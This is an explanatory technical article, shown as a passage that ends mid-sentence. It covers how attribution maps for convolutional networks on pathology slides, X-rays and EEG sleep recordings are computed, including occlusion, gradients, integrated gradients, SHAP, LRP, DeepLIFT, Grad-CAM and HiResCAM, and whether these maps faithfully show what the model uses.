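# Interpretable convolutional networks for medical images and signals, and whether attribution maps show what the model uses

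## The networks, the recordings and the question of faithfulness

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes small learned filters over an image or a signal. In medicine, these networks grade pathology slides, assign sleep stages to recordings of brain activity and flag disease on X-rays. The output is usually only a class or a probability, so developers often show it with an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. The map scores each part of the input (a pixel, a patch of tissue, a moment in the signal, a channel) by how much it contributed to the output.

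Medical researchers have seldom checked how closely attribution scores reflect what the network computes. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, cite a systematic review of radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021. The review found 490 studies that used end-to-end deep learning. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

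An attribution map can show what the model uses, highlight signs of the disease, and help a clinician, but evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does the others.

### From pixels and voltages to a score

Take a square of a digitised pathology slide, 224 pixels on a side. As input it is a grid of brightness values. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the nine products, stores the sum and moves one pixel along. For an image I and a filter W, the stored value at position (i, j) is

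s(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b I(i + a, j + b) · W(a, b)

The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, and each filter produces its own. Suppose a filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over evenly bright tissue it gives zero. Where a dark nucleus (brightness 80) borders paler tissue (brightness 200) on its right, the filter gives 3 × (200 − 80) = 360, and on the opposite edge of the nucleus it gives −360. Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them, over many labelled examples, in whatever direction reduces the error.

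The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces each value x with max(0, x), so 360 stays and −360 becomes 0. Pooling shrinks the feature map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The next layer's filters run over the whole stack of shrunken maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers build on those combinations in the same way. Each value deep in the network depends on a wide area of the original image, which is one reason why maps computed from late layers look blurry. Near the end, a global pooling step reduces each feature map to one number, as *Identifying tumor in pancreatic neuroendocrine neoplasms from Ki67 images using transfer learning* describes for pathology images. A final layer combines these numbers into a raw score for each class, called a logit. With two classes, the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a logit z into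 a probability, so a logit of 3 means about 0.95.

The same steps work on a sequence of numbers. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and thirty seconds of one channel at 100 samples per second make 3,000 values. *DeepSleepNet* (2017), a sleep-staging network by Supratak and colleagues, passes this raw signal through two parallel convolutional branches, each with four convolutional and two max-pooling layers. One branch begins with short filters, to locate patterns precisely in time, and the other with long filters, to measure their frequency precisely. *DeepSleepNet-Lite* (2021), a simplified version, explains its own filter sizes by this trade-off between time and frequency precision, which has long been known in signal processing.

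A made-up example shows what the long filters do. Suppose a filter has 50 weights that cover half a second of signal and trace six cycles of a 12 Hz sine wave. As it slides along a 12 Hz burst with an amplitude of 20 microvolts (40 from trough to peak), its output swings between roughly +500 and −500. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each tenth of a second. A 1 Hz wave measuring 75 microvolts from trough to peak never pushes the output above about 95, even though it is much larger than the burst. If the logit for a sleep stage is 0.01 times the largest pooled value, minus 2, the burst gives a logit of about 3 and the slow wave alone gives about −1.

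The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when one input value changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Here, each of the 50 samples under the filter at its best position has a gradient of 0.01 times the weight on that sample, and the other 2,950 samples have a gradient of zero. Many attribution methods start from gradients like these.

If the burst lasts two seconds, the gradient in this toy network marks only one half-second of it. Deleting that half-second barely changes the logit, because another part of the same burst then determines it. So even in a network with a single filter, there can be more than one reasonable answer to which part of the input the output depends on, and real networks have thousands of filters.

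### Slides: one label for thousands of patches

A whole-slide image is a high-magnification scan of a glass slide of tissue. It is too large for most networks to process in one piece, so software cuts it into patches, typically thousands. An encoder network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a further step merges the lists into one prediction. Often only the slide as a whole has a label. Training on labels for whole bags of patches, without labels for individual patches, is called multiple instance learning (MIL).

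*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a slide-level label reveals about where the lesion is. The study used BRACS, a public collection of 547 breast slides, each labelled with the most severe lesion that annotators marked. In slides labelled atypical, the lesion that determined the label covered a median of 0.17% of the slide. If a slide with that coverage yields 10,000 patches, the lesion fills the equivalent of about 17 of them.

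The slide label also omits some of the lesions present. Among the slides with expert outlines, 63% contained more than one subtype. Experts outlined atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that is not cancer, in many slides, but only 39% of those slides were labelled with it. The rest were labelled with a more serious lesion. Most of the atypical tissue that a network sees in training therefore has another lesion's label, so a heatmap for "atypical" may not closely match the outlines.

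Patch heatmaps have two further limits here. Pathologists separate atypical ductal hyperplasia from low-grade carcinoma in situ by its extent, about 2 mm or two duct spaces. A 224-pixel patch at the study's 20× magnification is only about a tenth of a millimetre wide, so no single patch can show that extent. The human reference is also unreliable. Hernandez and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in about half of the atypical cases, compared with more than nine in ten cases of invasive carcinoma.

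### Sleep recordings: one label for thirty seconds

A sleep study, or polysomnography, records EEG, eye movements and chin muscle tone through the night. Scorers divide the recording into 30-second scoring epochs and give each one a stage: Wake, N1, N2, N3 or REM (rapid eye movement sleep, R in manuals). The length has no biological basis; it dates from paper recordings, when one sheet could hold 30 seconds, according to *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs* (Follin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025).

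The table follows the 2007 rules of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) scoring manual, as given in *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice* (Tripathi, 2008). The entry for REM also draws on *Staging by the Book* (Hardarson, Popov and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites the manual's logic as computer code.

| Stage | What scorers look for | When the epoch gets the label |
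|---|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha rhythm: 8–13 Hz at the back of the head, clearest with eyes closed; blinks | Alpha fills more than half the epoch |
| N1 | Low-amplitude mixed activity, mostly 4–7 Hz; slow eye movements; sharp waves at the crown of the head | Mixed activity replaces alpha for more than half the epoch |
| N2 | Sleep spindles: bursts of 11–16 Hz lasting at least 0.5 s. K-complexes: a sharp negative wave, then a positive one, at least 0.5 s in all | A spindle, or a K-complex without an arousal, in the first half of the epoch or the last half of the one before |
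| N3 | Slow waves: 0.5–2 Hz, above 75 microvolts peak to peak | Slow waves fill at least 20% of the epoch |
| REM | Rapid eye movements; very low chin muscle tone; sawtooth waves of 2–6 Hz | Low-amplitude mixed EEG with rapid eye movements and low chin tone, without spindles or K-complexes |

The criteria can overlap, so the order of the checks matters. The code of Hardarson and colleagues checks for N3, Wake, REM, N2 and N1, in that order, and stops at the first check that succeeds. Epochs that pass none of the checks can take their stage from context. For example, N2 continues after a spindle until something ends it.

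These definitions have been stable. AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023) lists two changes to adult staging: a new name for alpha ("posterior dominant rhythm") and a note with tips on recognising slow waves. *A New Electrophysiological Approach to Sleep Microstructure*, a study that scored sleep under version 3, still defines a spindle as an 11–16 Hz burst lasting at least half a second.

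As with slides, the label leaves out detail. Follin and colleagues had a scorer label 48,000 five-second pieces and found 1.70 stage changes per minute, compared with 0.21 in the ordinary epochs. Hardarson and colleagues also note that experts agree completely on only a minority of epochs.

Some networks also receive less information than human scorers use. A spindle in the previous epoch can determine the label of the current one, and scorers identify REM partly from eye and chin signals. A network given only one EEG channel from the current epoch lacks this information, except for any eye or chin activity that leaks into that channel. When it correctly stages an epoch whose label depends on the missing information, it uses other cues, so an attribution map that matched the scoring manual perfectly would be suspect.

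### A good-looking map and a true one

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map marks the parts of the input that the model's output depends on. Plausibility is the degree to which the map looks right to a human expert, regardless of what the model does. Localization is a narrower measure of how much the map overlaps with an expert's outline of the lesion or event.

The contrast between faithfulness and plausibility took its usual form in research on language models, with Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Localization scores measure plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those that people marked, and an overlap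 score on a medical image makes the same comparison.

Suppose a hospital takes chest X-rays of its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small marker in the corner of the film. Pneumonia is more common among these patients, so a network can reduce its training error by using the marker. The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not medical evidence.

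One patient's film shows pneumonia as a white area in the right lung, and it also has the marker in the corner. The network's logit for pneumonia is 3.0, a probability of 0.95. An engineer paints healthy-looking lung over the white area, and the logit drops only to 2.9. When she restores the lung and erases the marker instead, the logit falls to −1.5, a probability of 0.18, so the network's correct diagnosis depended on the marker and hardly at all on the lung.

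Suppose there are two attribution maps of the original film. The first highlights the white area. A radiologist would approve of it and its localization score would be excellent, but it doesn't show what the network used. The second highlights the marker, which is faithful to the network but doesn't help the radiologist assess this patient's lungs. The second map is still much more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point in general terms and argues against using plausibility as the sole measure.

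An attribution map could highlight a lesion even if the network ignores it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in their breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, mention image structure, preprocessing and the model's built-in tendencies as possible causes. For example, a method that favours strong contrast will tend to highlight a white area in a dark lung whatever the network has learned. Durak and colleagues worry that nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by inspection.

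Many tests of faithfulness are more elaborate versions of the engineer's edits. Her case was easier because she had only two candidates to try. A real image has thousands of regions that can act jointly or stand in for one another, like the stretches of the spindle above, and painting over a region may create an image unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study* concludes that existing techniques cannot decide directly whether an explanation is faithful, and advises researchers not to claim that it is. Confirming a map is harder than refuting one, but this conclusion seems too strict if it means that we learn nothing from tests, since the engineer's edits would refute the map of the lung quite convincingly.

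### Explaining afterwards or building to be read

The explanations discussed so far are post-hoc, meaning that someone trains a network for accuracy and then applies a separate method to produce a map. The alternative is to build a network whose computation a person can follow, such as one whose score is a sum of visible contributions. Hardarson and colleagues' sleep-staging program is an extreme case, because the version they report has no learned stage classifier and logs why it rejected each stage (for example, slow waves filled 15% of the epoch, but N3 requires 20%).

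Durak and colleagues report that post-hoc methods dominate in radiology because the tools in use are mostly black boxes, and they see a strong argument for preferring a readable model where one performs comparably. Readable models are appealing because an explanation that is the computation itself cannot be unfaithful to it. In practice, many "readable" networks are readable only in their last step. The features that go into that step come from an ordinary convolutional network, so what they respond to still has to be explained.

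A map method that passes a test on one type of network may fail it on another, so each finding below includes the type of network tested. Many current image systems use a transformer instead of a convolutional encoder. A transformer splits the image into patches and combines information between every pair of patches using learned weights. All four slide encoders that Hernandez and colleagues tested are transformers, and so is the backbone of Poolpol and colleagues' MRI classifier. For sleep staging, Follin and colleagues retrained U-Sleep, which is fully convolutional, while in *NeuroSleepNet*, Dip, Motin and colleagues (2025) feed the output of convolutional layers into a transformer.

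## How attribution maps are computed

Let x be an input made up of pixels or voltages x₁, x₂, ..., and let S(x) be the network's logit for one class. An attribution method gives each xᵢ a number Rᵢ, its contribution to S(x). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) sort these methods into two groups in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Perturbation methods change the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. Backpropagation methods run the network forward once or a few times, then work backwards layer by layer from the logit to the input.

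### Occlusion

Occlusion automates the kind of edit that the engineer made to the chest X-ray. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With the logit as the output, the value for a region is

R = S(x) − S(x with the region replaced)

A positive value means the score fell when the square covered the region, and a negative value means it rose. A strong response inside the network doesn't guarantee much influence on the output. In one photograph of a car, the network's strongest feature map responded to writing on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel.

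The user chooses the size of the square, how far it moves at each step and what fills it. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey. The square's size can greatly change the map. When Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one photograph, only the larger squares gave a map centred on the main subject.

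In the toy spindle detector, deleting any half-second of a two-second burst leaves the detector's logit near 3, so a half-second window gives a map that is blank across the whole spindle. Deleting the entire burst with a two-second window lowers the logit to −2, so R = 5.

Occlusion is also slow, since every position needs its own forward pass. A 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 × 27 = 729 positions on a 224-pixel patch. A slide with 10,000 patches therefore needs more than seven million passes.

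### The plain gradient

The gradient is much cheaper, because one backward pass covers every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the fact that a linear function can approximate the network close to a given image:

S(x′) ≈ w · x′ + b, where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at the image x

Backpropagation computes all the wᵢ together, starting with the value 1 at the logit. At a convolutional layer it applies the same filters, flipped. At a max-pooling layer it sends the gradient to the position that held the maximum, and at a ReLU it passes the gradient back only if the unit's input was positive. The map shows |wᵢ| or, for a colour image, the largest |wᵢ| among a pixel's three colour channels.

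Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map no longer distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it. Users also have to decide whether to explain the logit or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit when they generated typical images of a class, because a class's probability can rise when the other classes' logits fall, even if its own logit stays the same.

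A gradient describes small changes only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. A medical network could behave the same way if, for example, its score stopped rising once a lesion was dark enough. The gradient at the lesion would then be 0 even though the lesion had produced the score.

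Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property sensitivity. If an input and a reference input differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature should get a non-zero attribution. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, which applies eight methods to brain MRI and chest X-rays, states that all eight have this property. The example above shows that this is false for the plain gradient, which is one of the eight.

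### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus developed deconvolution to find the image pattern that activated one unit deep in a network. During the forward pass, their method records which position held the largest value in each max-pooling block. It then sets all activations in the unit's layer to zero except the unit's own, and works back to the pixels by repeating three steps: it returns each value to its recorded position, sets negative values to zero, and applies the flipped filters.

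Simonyan and colleagues worked out that this procedure equals backpropagation except at the ReLU layers. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined the two ReLU rules into guided backpropagation. Let z be a unit's input on the forward pass and g the signal that reaches it on the way back. Each rule either passes g on or replaces it with zero:

- The plain gradient passes g if z > 0.
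- Deconvolution passes g if g > 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes g only if both are positive.

Four units with made-up values show the difference.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input z | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Backward signal g | 5 | 2 | −6 | −1 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

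Deconvolution passes a signal through unit B, which was switched off and had no effect on this output. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal through unit C, which was active and lowering the score. Neither method computes a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, but both produce a cleaner picture than the gradient does. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both, so its crisp outlines may carry little information about the class.

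### Gradient times input

This method multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to explain why one might multiply a gradient by its input. Capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, and someone invests 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in x₂. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital came from x₁. The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. A clinician who asks why the network gave a patient a particular score usually wants to know how much each input contributed to it.

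Multiplying by the input also means that a value of zero always gets zero attribution. If black is 0 in an X-ray, a black pixel gets none, even if the network relies on that part of the lung being dark. If the software first subtracts the average brightness, mid-grey pixels get zero attribution instead. An EEG wave crosses zero twice per cycle, so the map of a 12 Hz spindle falls to zero 24 times per second, even if the network detects the spindle perfectly.

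Biases, the constants that a network adds inside its units, cause a different problem. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

at the point (1, 1). The output is 1 and both gradients are 1, so the two inputs get 1 each. The attributions sum to 2, twice the output. The missing −1 belongs to the bias, which has no place on the map.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to solve both problems. The user picks a baseline x̄, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

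Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

For relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where the sum inside the ReLU is 2α − 1. This sum is negative on the first half of the line and positive on the second, so the gradient with respect to each input is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

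For 1 − relu(1 − x), the gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average is again 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, so integrated gradients recover the whole rise, which the plain gradient does not capture.

In both examples the attributions add up exactly to the change in output. This property is called completeness:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x̄)

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, a comparison of seven methods on EEG networks, used 100 points and a baseline of zeros.

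Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the sum at 1, because the output is 0 at both baselines. But x₁ no longer changes along the line from the baseline to the input, so its attribution is 0 and that of x₂ is 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and contains no signal. They used a black image for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the lesions' boundaries. That may be right, but a healthy retina isn't black, and a baseline with the colour of healthy tissue might have produced different attributions.

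For EEG, a zero baseline is a flat line, which may not mean "nothing there" because living brains don't produce one. In *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022) argue that this baseline is often inappropriate and correct for it with Shapley values from game theory.

### Shapley values and SHAP

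A Shapley value divides a result among the players who produced it together. In a network, the players are the input features and the result is the output. Features are added one at a time to an "empty" input, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP is a widely used family of methods that estimate these values. With n features there are n! orders, so software has to sample them or group pixels into larger regions. It also has to fill in values for the features not yet added, and choosing these values is much like choosing a baseline.

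Kawai and colleagues computed Shapley estimates for ten extra recordings, compared them with integrated gradients and used the difference to correct the maps of all other recordings. The two methods can give different results, although Kawai and colleagues treat them as equivalent when integrated gradients use the right baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credit x₁ with the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is added, and each input is second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

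The correction does work for one kind of network that Kawai and colleagues tested, which processes each electrode separately and adds up the results at the end. In that network, an electrode's total doesn't depend on the other electrodes, so the two methods differ by the same amount in every recording. In networks that mix electrodes earlier, the difference may vary between recordings.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

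Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity to hand back through the network. Call the amount that a unit holds its relevance. At the start, the output unit has relevance S(x) and all others have none. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i sent zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ·xᵢ to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions plus the bias, the commonest rule is

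Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the rule is known as the ε-rule.

Suppose a unit has relevance 6, no bias, and inputs that contribute 4, 1 and −2, for a total of 3. LRP divides the relevance in proportion to these contributions, so the inputs receive 4/3, 1/3 and −2/3 of it, or 8, 2 and −4. These shares add up to the original 6, a property called conservation. The first input's share is larger than the unit's entire relevance. Individual shares can become very large when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

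When a unit has a bias, relevance is conserved only if the bias also receives a share. For example, the unit relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) has relevance 1, and its terms sum to 1. Each input contributes 1 to that sum, so each receives 1/1 × 1 = 1, as with gradient times input. The bias receives −1, which brings the total relevance from 2 to 1.

The ε-rule also needs an activation function that gives 0 for an input of 0, such as ReLU. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats a warning by Ancona and colleagues that LRP otherwise behaves erratically. At each activation function f, the ε-rule in effect multiplies by f(z)/z. The sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is about 0.5 when z is near zero, so at z = 0.01 this ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. A few inputs can then receive most of the relevance. Other LRP rules can give quite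 different maps for the same image, and pathology researchers have adapted some of these rules to slides.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also works backwards in this manner but, like integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline. It runs the network once on each and records every unit's input, z for the real case and z̄ for the baseline. On the way back, it replaces the slope of each activation function with the average slope between the two:

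(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

In relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the unit's input rises from −1 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), while its output rises from 0 to 1. The average slope is 1/2, so DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 each to x₁ and x₂. In 1 − relu(1 − x), the average slope is also 1/2, and x changes by 2, so x gets 1. These values match those from integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT computes them with two forward passes and one backward pass. In larger networks the match is only approximate, although Ancona and colleagues usually found it close.

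*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also lists as an advantage that DeepLIFT avoids the sudden jumps in attribution that biases cause. For example, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 0 at (0.49, 0.49), and gradient times input gives each input an attribution of 0. At (0.51, 0.51) the output is only 0.02, but gradient times input gives each input 0.51. DeepLIFT gives each 0.01.

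The formula above is DeepLIFT's rescale rule; DeepLIFT also has a second rule, called reveal-cancel. Ancona and colleagues also found that the rescale rule no longer satisfies completeness in networks that multiply one activation by another. Many recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, do this in their gates.

### Which methods are secretly the same

| Method | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | 1 − relu(1 − x) at 2 |
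|---|---|---|
| Change in output from zero input | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The rows for LRP and gradient times input match because, as Ancona and colleagues proved, the two methods are identical, for a negligible ε, in any network whose only activation function is ReLU. The table also shows that the ε-rule doesn't avoid the flat-gradient problem in a ReLU network with biases, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding it.

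If the network has no biases either, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same map as the other two methods. So do integrated gradients, which the proposition of Ancona and colleagues doesn't cover. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the logit. The gradient is therefore the same all along the line from zero to the input, and averaging it changes nothing. The values in the resulting map add up to the logit.

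Occlusion can still differ from the other four methods. For relu(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), the four methods attribute 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, but occluding x₁ by setting it to zero lowers the output by only 2, because a ReLU's output cannot go below zero. Occlusion and the other four methods all agree only when the network behaves linearly.

Most real networks have biases, so all four methods rarely match, but a match between LRP and gradient times input is not rare. *Towards best practice* tested both on two EEG networks. One uses only ReLU, so the two methods were equivalent there and their agreement was not independent support. The other, EEGNet, uses a different activation function (ELU), so the methods can disagree.

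### Grad-CAM and the averaging problem

Grad-CAM doesn't go back to the pixels. It stops at a convolutional layer, normally the last one, where Selvaraju and colleagues expect the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map in that layer, with Z positions. The method takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the logit at every position of every feature map.
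2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives it one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero: L = relu(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it over the top.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified a flaw in the averaging step. A network may treat the same feature differently in different places, and the average erases this. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each gradient by the feature value at the same position and only then adds up the maps:

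L = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. A single two-by-two feature map shows the difference. Let the logit be a weighted sum of the map's four values, with a separate weight for each position. The gradient at each position is then that position's weight.

| Position | Feature value | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
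| Top right | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is 4·0 + 1·3 + 1·1 + 0·0 = 4. The mean gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM's map is the same as the feature map and is brightest at the top left. The network multiplies the value at that position by zero, so it can't change the logit. HiResCAM marks the top right most strongly, and its values add up to the logit of 4.

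Averaging can also hide places that the network used. If the bottom-right weight changes from 0 to −8, the logit is still 4 and the HiResCAM map stays the same, because the feature value there is 0. But the mean gradient is now −1, so every Grad-CAM value is zero or negative, and step 3 leaves a blank map.

How often this flaw matters depends on how the network ends. If the network averages each feature map to one number and applies a single final layer, the gradient is the same at every position of a map. Averaging the gradient then changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM weight the feature maps identically. Standard ResNets and DenseNets, two popular families of image networks, end this way, so the flaw doesn't affect Grad-CAM maps from their last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which positions raised the score in networks that go straight from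 the feature maps to one fully connected layer, as in the example. Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers.

HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to positions in the feature map. The value at each position depends on a wide area of the image, so a bright cell over a lesion doesn't prove that the network used the pixels beneath it.

Draelos and Carin also compared the methods on ordinary photographs, using a ResNet and a DenseNet that they had altered so that the maps could differ. They measured each map's distance from the locations that the network used. The distance was zero for HiResCAM, but this adds nothing to the proof, since the formula for those locations is the HiResCAM formula. Grad-CAM's maps misrepresented the network's calculation, yet they overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM, with the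 ResNet), and crowd workers judged them to be more focused on the object for most classes.

Draelos and Carin show the opposite error on chest CT scans. For two lung findings, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected a network that was using the right organ. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem occurs in medical images but not how often.

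Grad-CAM has several variants. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. ScoreCAM uses no gradients and instead weights each feature map by the network's confidence scores.

### Settings and resolution

| Method | What the user chooses | Smallest unit on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Window size, step, filling | Roughly the window |
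| Plain gradient | Logit or probability, signed or absolute values | Pixel or time sample |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Unit or class to start from | Pixel or time sample |
| Gradient times input | Which input value counts as zero | Pixel or time sample |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline, number of points | Pixel or time sample |
| SHAP | Grouping of features, stand-in for absent ones, number of samples | Pixel or group |
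| LRP | Propagation rule, ε | Pixel or time sample |
| DeepLIFT | Baseline, rescale or reveal-cancel rule | Pixel or time sample |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Layer, whether to drop negative values | One cell of the feature map |

The last convolutional layer of VGG, an older image network, has 14 × 14 positions, so one Grad-CAM cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Enlarging the map smooths the edges between cells but adds no information. The loss of spatial detail can be more serious in EEG. If a network merges the electrode signals in an early layer, the later feature maps have no electrode axis, so Grad-CAM can show when something happened but not where on the scalp.

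Pixel-level attribution maps often look like noise. One remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. The user must choose the amount of noise and the number of copies, and the resulting map describes the network's average behaviour on the noisy copies rather than on the original image.

Displaying a map also involves choices. EEG researchers often average each electrode's attributions over time and draw the result as a coloured scalp map. If the values are signed, strong positive and negative stretches cancel out, and an important electrode can look unimportant. Grad-CAM software usually rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, so the spot with the highest value gets the same colour whether it added 3 or 0.03 to the logit.

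## What mathematics shows about attribution maps

The problems in this section follow from how the attribution methods and the classifiers are built, so a better baseline or colour scale would not remove them. How much each result matters for a medical network depends largely on whether the network satisfies the result's assumptions.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Suppose one EEG electrode records a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat, while a second electrode records only the heartbeat:

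x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The simplest example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two electrodes. The first records a signal s plus the heartbeat, x₁, and the second records only the heartbeat, x₂. The signal and the heartbeat are independent. The best linear score for recovering s is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

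A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with channel 1 and 0.04 with channel 2. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

When s = 1 and d = 3, the electrodes read 4 and 3 and the score is 1. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both attribute 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. Occlusion also attributes −3 to x₂, since setting it to zero raises the score from 1 to 4. The attribution to x₂ therefore describes the model correctly. But it would mislead a neurologist who took it to mean that the brain signal reaches the second electrode, and Haufe and colleagues warn about surgeons deciding where to cut based on such evidence.

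Their remedy converts the weights w into what they call an activation pattern:

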